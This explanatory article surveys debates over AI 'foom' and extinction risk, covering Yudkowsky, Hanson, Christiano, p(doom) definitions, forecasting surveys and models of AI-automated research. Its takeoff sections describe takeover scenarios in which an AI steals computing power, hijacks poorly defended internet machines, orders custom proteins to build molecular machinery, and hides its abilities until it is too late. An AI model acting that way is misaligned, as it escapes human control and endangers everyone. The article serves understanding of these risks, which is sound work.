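# AI foom and extinction risk: Yudkowsky's claims, Geoffrey Hinton's position, and what surveys of experts and non-experts show

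## The two claims and the people who make them

Foom is the idea that an AI system able to improve itself could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks, too quickly for anyone outside the process to react. AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or very nearly all humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, is the best-known defender of both claims. He expects a very fast rise to superhuman AI and thinks humanity would then almost certainly die. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of today's AI, also warns that AI could wipe out humanity, but he usually puts the odds far lower.

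This was mostly an argument among specialists until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. An online panic followed, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Millions of people suddenly saw alarming percentages from famous people, many of them answers to different questions.

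### The vocabulary

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people disagree about how long it would take. Foom is the nickname for a fast (or "hard") takeoff. A slow (or "soft") takeoff would take years, and the economy would change visibly before superintelligence arrived. Much of the dispute is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones.

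Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and Yudkowsky's main opponent on takeoff speed, predicts a "slow" takeoff, by which he means that the world economy will complete a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) points out that it now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of roughly 19% a year, so even the slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen. On Alexander's account, Yudkowsky's fast takeoff could last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

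Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals. AI takeover, or loss of control, means that AI systems gain lasting power over humanity, whether or not people die. Extinction means that everyone dies. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and anything else that ruins humanity's prospects as permanently, such as an inescapable dystopia.

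Finally, p(doom) is a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes one of these disasters. The term started as slang and now appears in newspapers. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

### Yudkowsky and Hinton

Yudkowsky (born 1979) dropped out of school in eighth grade because of chronic health problems and taught himself, without attending high school or college. In 2000 he founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which at first tried to work out how to build a "friendly" AI. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk has taken place. He has been influential mainly through his writing, which the philosopher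 Nick Bostrom drew on for the 2014 book *Superintelligence* and which the standard university textbook on AI discusses. MIRI has since concluded that further AI development leads to extinction by default, and it now focuses on policy and public communication. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs and said countries should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data center. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestseller arguing the claim in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

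Hinton (born 1947) earned a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge and a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh, then built his career on neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain that learn from examples. In 1983–1985 he used tools from statistical physics to create the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns to recognize characteristic elements in a set of data. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) highlights that work in explaining his half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. A 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, the method by which a network adjusts its internal connections to reduce its errors. Developers still use it to train AI. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton* profile records that he received the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He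 left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and has said that a part of him regrets his life's work. LeCun disagrees with him about the danger. Axios quotes LeCun as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### Fast takeoff does not imply extinction, or the reverse

Foom is a claim about speed, while the extinction claim is about what a superintelligence would do and whether anyone could stop it. A person can consistently hold both claims, neither, or only one of them, which gives four positions. The reasoning in the table largely follows Alexander's discussion of why takeoff speed matters.

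| | High extinction risk | Low extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Alignment has to work the first time, because nobody gets to test it on weaker versions. If it fails, the AI is already too strong to stop. | A single developer controls the whole process, has prepared well, and can do everything right without waiting for rivals or governments. |
| **Slow takeoff** | Everyone can see the danger coming, but companies and countries are competing, nobody is in a position to call a halt, and control slips away a little at a time. | Weaker systems go wrong first, in ways people can recover from. Researchers learn from the failures and governments have years to act. |

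Yudkowsky belongs in the top left, and Christiano in the bottom left. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at only about one in three, but he has long considered AI takeover a serious danger. According to Axios, he wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

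The top-right position is the hardest of the four to defend. It requires the winning developer to have solved alignment in advance, without experiments on any comparable system, so only someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy can plausibly hold it.

Speed still matters to survival. A faster takeoff would allow fewer attempts at alignment and leave people less time to respond to events, so most people who become convinced of foom should also raise their estimate of extinction risk. But evidence that AI progress is accelerating doesn't show that the resulting systems would have murderous goals, and even proof that takeoff must last ten years would not rule out extinction afterward.

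### The ladder of outcomes

When a news story gives "the risk from AI" as a percentage, the figure may be the probability of any of the following events, which differ enormously in scale.

1. **An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.** A single airliner crash could reach the death count. Forecasters consider this rung quite likely: in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert (the one in the middle when all the answers stand in order) gave it 62% by 2050.

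2. **More than a million people die.** That is about one person in 8,000. This threshold figures in Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts.

3. **More than 10% of humanity dies within five years.** This would be over 800 million people, far more than died in the Second World War. Forecasting tournaments often reserve the word "catastrophe" for it.

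4. **Humanity permanently loses power over its own future.** AI systems run the world, and people cannot take it back.

5. **Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive.** Forecasters count this as extinction. It would mean the death of all but about one person in 1.6 million.

The last definition comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 forecasters spent months making predictions and arguing over them. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote up the tournament's results on AI. The 5,000 threshold matters because an AI could destroy civilization without reaching the fifth rung. One argument in the tournament was that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of hunting them down.

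The fourth rung does not really belong on a scale of deaths, because a takeover might begin with a massacre or leave everyone alive and even comfortable. It ranks near the top because it is permanent. Survivors of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity can rebuild, while a permanently disempowered humanity, by definition, cannot recover. Some people therefore consider a takeover nearly as bad as extinction, though others, who care mainly about whether they and their children live, do not.

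Labels such as "catastrophic" are a poor guide to how severe an outcome is. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the summary of the 272-expert study, defines an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A purely financial disaster can therefore qualify, at the same sum that the Forecasting Research Institute uses for its lowest severity level. The top severity level in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, from the same project as the study, begins at a million deaths and extends to a threat to humanity's existence.

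In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from each of 18 AI risks within five years. Six weeks later, Hubinger put the chance that all humans would die within ten years at more than 10%. The two figures don't confirm each other, because a large enough cybercrime wave could count as a catastrophic outcome without killing everyone.

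### Event, period, condition

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) argues that a probability of doom is meaningless unless the speaker specifies the event, the period and any conditions. "P(doom)" can refer to the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence, if anyone does. King recommends dropping the term.

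People can seem to disagree about p(doom) only because they mean different events by it. In an example from the discussion under King's post, Alice gives a p(doom) of 90% and Bob gives 5%, but Alice means disempowerment and Bob means extinction. Bob accepts disempowerment as a consequence of building AI, but he considers it 95% likely, so he and Alice nearly agree on its probability. People can also give the same number while expecting different outcomes. *Taboo p(doom)* describes two such people, one of whom expects AI to strip human bodies for their atoms while the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies. Preventing these two outcomes might take quite different measures.

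The tournament forecasts varied with the outcome, the date and the assumptions given. The AI experts' median forecast by 2100 was 12% for a catastrophe on the third rung and 3% for extinction. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, put the same catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when Hadshar's colleagues asked them to assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070.

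Conditions cause the most trouble in Yudkowsky's case, since his central claim is explicitly conditional: *if* anyone builds it. Leaving aside disasters from weaker AI, the arithmetic is

P(extinction) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(extinction, given that someone builds it).

Suppose one person thinks superintelligence would kill everyone with 95% probability but sees only a 20% chance that anyone builds it this century. Another is certain that someone will build it this century but thinks it would kill everyone with 19% probability. Both put the overall chance of extinction at 19%, but the first has strong reason to support a ban, while the second might prefer to fund alignment research.

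Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), partly for this reason. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he objects that a useful number would depend on what people do about the danger, that people with the same number "may have wildly different models", and that people now treat the figure socially like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. Several readers of the post were unconvinced. One replied that it is reasonable to ask about the probability of AI takeover, especially of someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's. Another objected to the post's own suggestion, which was to ask how likely doom is if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques. This reader argued that developers will be using different techniques by then, so the answer could greatly overstate the danger.

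An estimate of the risk can also be ambiguous because it may express either a person's own view or their all-things-considered view. Their own view is what they conclude from the arguments alone, while their all-things-considered view also gives weight to the opinions of other informed people, who may be far less or far more worried. The two estimates can differ severalfold, and Hinton has given both kinds.

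## How foom was supposed to work: Yudkowsky's argument and its first critics

The idea behind foom comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a 1965 paper, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, better than the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine "could design even better machines". Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) takes Good's paper as its starting point.

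The passage gives no reason why the improvements should keep coming, or come quickly. A machine might design a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 1% better still, and the improvements could stop there. In late 2008 Yudkowsky tried to give a reason in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

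In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, an AI developed by a company, university, hedge fund or government begins to improve itself and doesn't level off. It rewrites its software and rents or steals more computers. By the time the easy gains run out, it is smart enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make custom proteins, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular machinery. After that it no longer needs human industry. Even so, Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that foom need not end badly.

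The case for this scenario comes down to five premises:

1. An AI that spends its intelligence on becoming more intelligent gets large returns, which it can reinvest.
2. Human evolution shows no sign that intelligence becomes steeply harder to improve, and the human brain is far from the best possible design.
3. A mind that redesigns itself can progress much faster than people who improve their tools.
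4. Much of the growth can run on computers that already exist, without waiting for new chip factories.
5. The first project to take off pulls so far ahead that nobody catches up.

### Returns on reinvestment

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splits that each one causes. In a loose analogy for AI, an improvement of size *x* makes possible another of size *kx*. If the first improvement adds 10 points to some measure of ability, the next adds 10*k* points.

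| | *k* = 0.7 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st improvement | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd improvement | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 3rd improvement | 4.9 | 10 | 16.9 |
| 10th improvement | 0.4 | 10 | 106 |
| 20th improvement | 0.01 | 10 | 1,462 |
| Total gain after 20 | 33 | 200 | 6,302 |

At 0.7, the total can never pass 10 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 33 points, however long the AI keeps trying. At 1, it climbs steadily. At 1.3, the last few steps add more than all the earlier ones combined.

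Yudkowsky gave a realistic example of the low case, with *k* at 0.2, in *Recursion, Magic* (2008). An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own code. If that makes it 20% faster, it has time to find a few more savings, which raise the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, and eventually to a limit of 25%.

A *k* above 1 is not enough for foom, which needs a high *k* and very little waiting between steps. The table counts steps, not hours. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. The reaction was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth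 of a second.

Yudkowsky's report describes three cases. With *k* below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. With *k* slightly above 1, AI grows roughly as the world economy does, which is how he read Hanson's position. With *k* well above 1 and quick reinvestment, AI capability grows explosively. Yudkowsky intended his evidence to support the third case.

Part of his argument was that the middle is narrow. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he wrote that a process feeding on itself should either peter out or go foom, and that a pace humans could follow would take "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". But compound growth doesn't work that way. Its equation is

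dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt) if y starts at 1,

and, as a reader commented under the post, the growth rate *m* can take any value. Yudkowsky's own illustration in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) is a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. An owner who spends the interest gets $25,000 over fifty years, while one who reinvests it at the same rate ends up with about $115,000. That is a big difference, and nobody has to react within hours.

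Yudkowsky partly answered this with an analogy. Most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people, and he thought most possible growth rates are likewise far too fast or too slow for them to follow. Another reader pointed out that AI doesn't start at a random point in that range, because humans build it at human speed with parts from the human economy. This seems right, at least for the early stages. The mathematics allows foom but doesn't make it likely, so the case for it has to rest on evidence about *k*.

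### What human evolution can show

Most of that evidence is about our ancestors. By Yudkowsky's rough dates, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million more to get to modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, the second stage should have taken much longer.

Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with fewer cells, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain should have shrunk to save energy. Instead it grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so he concludes that the benefits of extra thinking must have kept outweighing the energy it used.

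And natural selection did all this without foresight. A gene that gives its carriers a 3% advantage needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. Engineers can plan ahead and test a design within hours, so Yudkowsky expected them to make progress more easily.

This is decent evidence against the fizzle, or at least against versions of it in which each step is exponentially harder than the last. It is weak evidence for any particular value of *k*, since nothing in the fossil record distinguishes 1.05 from 1.3, and Yudkowsky conceded that brain sizes reveal very little about the size of the returns. The fossils also show only how brains responded to outside pressure, so he had to assume that the same difficulty curve would hold for a mind improving itself.

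In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the deep learning researcher François Chollet argued against the idea of a brain that gets smarter on its own. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, that most human ability lies in language, books and tools, and that a better brain without better surroundings would soon stop improving. Chollet added that science already improves itself, yet needs ever more researchers to keep up a roughly steady pace.

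Yudkowsky had considered part of this in 2013. He allowed that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees might come from a one-time gain, the ability to pass on knowledge. But he argued that humans may have barely acquired this ability, since they teach each other slowly and imperfectly, while AI systems could copy a thousand Einsteins and transfer whole skills between them. He also argued that culture can't explain the whole gap, because chimpanzees would probably never understand algebra however much knowledge they could share.

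That answers Chollet's point about environment fairly well, but his point about diminishing returns less well. Yudkowsky's best answer to the second point is that human researchers have never been able to upgrade their own brains, so the history of science lacks the crucial feedback. That may be right, but discoveries would still get harder for a better brain, and he had no measurement of whether the feedback would outweigh the growing difficulty.

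### How much room is there above the brain?

Yudkowsky thinks there is enormous room to improve on the human brain. He has estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, and he thinks its "software" is worse. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who works on AI and computer hardware, disputes both claims in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023).

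Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. Cutting the energy a millionfold would leave about one electron volt per operation, which is less than ordinary computing needs to be reliable. "Reversible" computers might manage it, but probably with serious drawbacks in size, materials or errors. Cannell adds that being far from a physical limit doesn't make a design inefficient, just as a car isn't inefficient because it is far slower than light. On software, Cannell argues that evolution tested neural circuits for half a billion years and AI researchers ended up copying much the same solutions, so they are unlikely to find a design thousands of times better.

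Even if Cannell is right about energy, a data center can use millions of times more power than a brain, and its size isn't limited by the need to fit through a birth canal. Cannell claims only that nobody can greatly outdo the brain using the same amount of energy, not that the brain is the smartest thing possible. So the objection counts against an AI that becomes superintelligent overnight on a modest cluster, but only weakly against one that has a hundred thousand chips.

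Yudkowsky also expected a well-designed AI to exploit the speed of chips, which run through billions of steps a second, while neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times. Cannell replies that efficient chips get their computing power from doing many things at once, as brains do. The hardware behind modern AI mostly fits Cannell's description.

### Better tools or a better mind

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another. It would keep the improvements to itself, then expand suddenly once it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked investors what it would take to believe this.

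Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, decades before most people used them. Hanson thought that if tools that help build better tools could let a team take over the world, Engelbart's had about as good a chance as any would get. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that tools also need "thousands of small insights", which build up across a large community of makers and users.

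Yudkowsky replied that a mouse makes its user perhaps 10% better at some tasks but cannot design better mice. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, he argued, the outcome might have been different. He said that inventors' brains had stayed the same in every earlier technological revolution, whereas an AI could improve the inventor.

His own example of such an AI is awkward for his argument, though. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could revise its rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without ever having played a human. Then it ran out of useful changes, and Lenat couldn't get it going again. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. If so, access to its own code is not enough for an AI to keep improving.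 He expected the real foom only once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. A reader objected that this requirement could give the world years or decades of warning.

### Spare hardware

A self-improving AI might not have to wait for better chips. *Hard Takeoff* describes one that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to finish its planned changes. It takes over poorly defended machines on the internet, or rents a bigger cloud, and gets 10,000 times the computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five. Every later improvement also runs on the larger system, so *k* may rise from below 1 to above it, as a uranium pile goes critical when someone adds more bricks. Yudkowsky imagined an AI expanding five-thousandfold in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took five million years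 to grow fivefold.

Cannell objects that modern AI can't install an upgrade so easily. It has to design a better learning system and then train it, which takes a huge amount of computing. Cannell guessed in 2023 that training a human-level AI would require between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and that the world's high-end AI chips, fewer than a million in all, could perform about 10^26 a day. If each further level takes ten times as much computing as the last, one step past human level would occupy all those chips for ten days on the high estimate. On the low estimate, an AI that somehow controlled them all might climb three levels in a week.

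The chip count is badly out of date, as Cannell warned it would be, but the delay is real. It makes a takeoff within hours hard to believe, though it would not prevent one over months. It also doesn't apply to improvements that need no retraining, such as better ways of using an existing model.

### One winner or many

Hanson's deeper disagreement was about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. He thought a leader's advantage widens when early wins make later ones easier or when designs depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks, common standards and dependence on suppliers narrow it. He thought farming and industry had spread fairly evenly, largely because information leaked. In his view, if AI progress also comes in many small pieces, no single project can hoard enough of them to get far ahead of everyone else.

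Yudkowsky accepted the list but weighted its items differently. Humans outpaced chimpanzees because improvements in human genes never reached the chimpanzees, while poorer countries catch up by importing technology. He expected AI designs to be too different from one another to share improvements easily. A project seven days ahead could then extend its lead until no other project could catch up. But he expected a single winner mainly because he thought *k* would be so large that nothing else would matter much, so this premise depends heavily on the first. He admitted that the rapid progress of open-source chess programs, whose developers shared their advances, had moved him some way toward Hanson's view.

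Even Hanson's version might not go well for people, because an economy of AI systems could trade improvements that nobody could install in a human brain.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Christiano argued for gradual progress in a 2018 essay and debated it with Yudkowsky in an online chat in September 2021. He holds that a slightly worse AI will already have done most of what the first world-changing AI can do, and that people will have put it to use. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will likewise come before AI that is great at it. He still expected an intelligence explosion, but one that builds up visibly, with each step coming sooner than the last. Once AI has doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three.

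Yudkowsky answered that technology that almost works often has almost no effect. He saw "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a *k* of 0.999 and one of 1.001, and he noted that no one before the Wright brothers had built an airplane that flew 80% as well as theirs. He thought a mediocre self-improving AI might come a month, or an hour, before a great one. He also expected regulators to keep useful AI out of much of the economy. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander adds on Yudkowsky's side that an AI planning something might hide its abilities, in which case growth would look normal until the end.

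Yudkowsky and Christiano returned repeatedly to chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like ours but who have never developed advanced technology. Yudkowsky argued that if a small change to a brain once made that much difference, a small change to an AI could do so again. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy gains remained available. AI companies constantly select for usefulness, so they would find such gains early. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. Its revenue would leap when it hired one, but few firms make that mistake. Christiano's reply is a good one, and Alexander found it persuasive, but it assumes that developers can tell which gains are within reach.

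Christiano expected AI to attract hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of dollars before anything like superintelligence existed. He also expected coding assistants to improve gradually until they sped up programming a great deal. Yudkowsky doubted that investment on this scale would come first, and he wouldn't have been surprised to see coding assistants stagnate for five years or leap ahead in two. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and programmers rely on the assistants, so Christiano did better on both counts. He did worse on Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. He expected competitors to reduce its profit margins, but it became the world's most valuable company.

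Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found something to bet on. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky deserves a little credit for this, since he had thought the result about twice as likely as Christiano did. The result shows that progress was faster than either of them expected, but it doesn't show that a foom took place.

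### What deep learning has borne out

Yudkowsky was right that machine intelligence would not stall just below the human level, that one system could become good at a wide range of subjects, and that AI would sometimes go from weak to superhuman quickly, as it did in Go. The leading labs have also stopped publishing much of their best work, as his scenario required.

The mechanism he described has held up much worse. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI rewriting its source code, but today's systems consist mostly of billions of numbers produced by enormous training runs, not written by people. One of the first commenters under that post predicted roughly this in 2008, saying that the code would be small and already well optimized, that the "mind" would be a vast mass of learned connections, and that the AI might have little luck reorganizing it. Developers now use AI to help design its successors,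 but each new generation still has to be trained.

Yudkowsky also underrated hardware. He wrote in 2013 that predicting AI from the growth of computing power seemed "entirely pointless", but the amount of computing used in training has turned out to be one of the better predictors of what a system can do. AI designs have also proved similar enough to share, since nearly all the leading developers build on the same basic architecture, the transformer. Several companies have kept pace with one another, much as Hanson would have expected.

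In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI that can predict the structure of proteins is about to outgrow human control. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but it was a specialized program with no general intelligence, and it has not led to molecular factories.

None of this settles whether *k* exceeds 1 when AI does the research by itself, because humans and rapidly growing budgets have driven much of the progress so far. The smoothness of that progress doesn't help much in deciding between the two sides either, since, as Alexander observes, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth "until we suddenly die". The record is evidence against a lone program becoming superintelligent in an afternoon, but it is much less informative about a company whose AI systems do the research between training runs.

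## The present form of the argument: AI that automates AI research

Most people who argue today that an intelligence explosion could happen have in mind a company whose AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this view. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

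They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on one that comes from software alone, meaning better algorithms, data and code on roughly the same stock of chips. Getting more and better chips usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately.

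### How the loop works

As AI systems get better and faster at research, they add to an AI company's effective research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

The workforce could be enormous. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, then

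10^13 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research rather than to serve customers.

Better software can then expand the workforce by letting the same chips run more AI researchers or by making each one more capable. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because of better software. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

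Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example, but people still do much of the work. An AI that could do every part of AI research would remove this dependence on people.

### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

Whether the loop speeds up depends on a contest between a growing workforce and increasingly difficult problems. Chan and colleagues model it with an equation from the economics of innovation:

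dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is software quality and *E* is effective research labor. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that the same workforce can produce.

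Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Replacing *E* with a multiple of *A* and dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, it stays the same, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β, so the dividing line is at *r* = 1.

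In this model, if the workforce grows steadily by 10% a year, the software eventually improves by about *r* × 10% a year. When the software is itself the workforce, that improvement feeds back into the workforce's growth. If *r* is 1.4, growth rises from 10% to roughly 14% and keeps accelerating, while if *r* is 0.8, it falls to roughly 8% and keeps slowing.

The historical estimates come from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Chan and colleagues report that it found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Averaging the underlying figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

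Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The table below shows their calculation through nine doublings, along with results from the same formula for lower values of *r* with β unchanged.

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* ≈ 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
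| 2nd doubling | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| 5th doubling | 7.9 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 9th doubling | 13.8 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| All nine | 6.3 years | 3.4 years | 17 months |
| Pace afterward, compared with the start | 0.3 times | Same | 11 times |

With *r* near 1.4, the pace of progress rises more than tenfold in about a year and a half. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. With *r* at 0.8, the pace falls by more than two-thirds, but the software still becomes 512 times better in a little over six years. An *r* below 1 rules out an explosion but still allows large gains. In Yudkowsky's model, by contrast, a *k* below 1 puts a ceiling on how far the AI can improve.

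The estimated λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the usual version of the equation, in which λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping *r* the same modestly lengthens the tenfold acceleration, from 17 months to about 23, but the value of *r* is much less certain.

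### Diminishing returns

Chollet's point that science needs more and more researchers to keep up its pace holds in agriculture, drug development and computer hardware. The value of *r* already accounts for this, so the evidence on diminishing returns is only as reliable as the estimates of *r*.

Those estimates are rough. Their 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labor by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which may include too many people or too few.

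Chan and colleagues give several reasons the true value of *r* could be higher or lower. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the apparent software progress may really have come from more chips. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. That would make the estimates of *r* too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training, which would make them too low. They also measure how efficiently companies train models, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the models run.

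On this evidence, *r* seems somewhat more likely than not to be above 1, but 0.8 is entirely plausible. The equation must also fail eventually, because software can't improve forever on the same chips. At that point, *r* drops below 1 even if it started higher.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and adding a million researchers doesn't add any chips. Suppose a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training runs. When those runs become ten times bigger, the same chips can carry out only a tenth as many experiments. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu whose limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in this way. Better algorithms wouldn't remove the obstacle, because they would make the experiments and the large runs equally more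 efficient.

Experiments may not have to grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might help improve those predictions. But researchers may learn little from tiny experiments about what works at the largest scale. The need for larger experiments seems to be the obstacle most likely to stop the loop, since it could do so even if the historical estimates of *r* are right.

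### Data

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Human demonstrations may not help much either once AI surpasses the people giving them. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided the problem by letting models attempt tasks and learn from whether they succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, because a system can make a change, run a test and see whether performance improves. In biology, feedback often comes from slow and expensive laboratory work.

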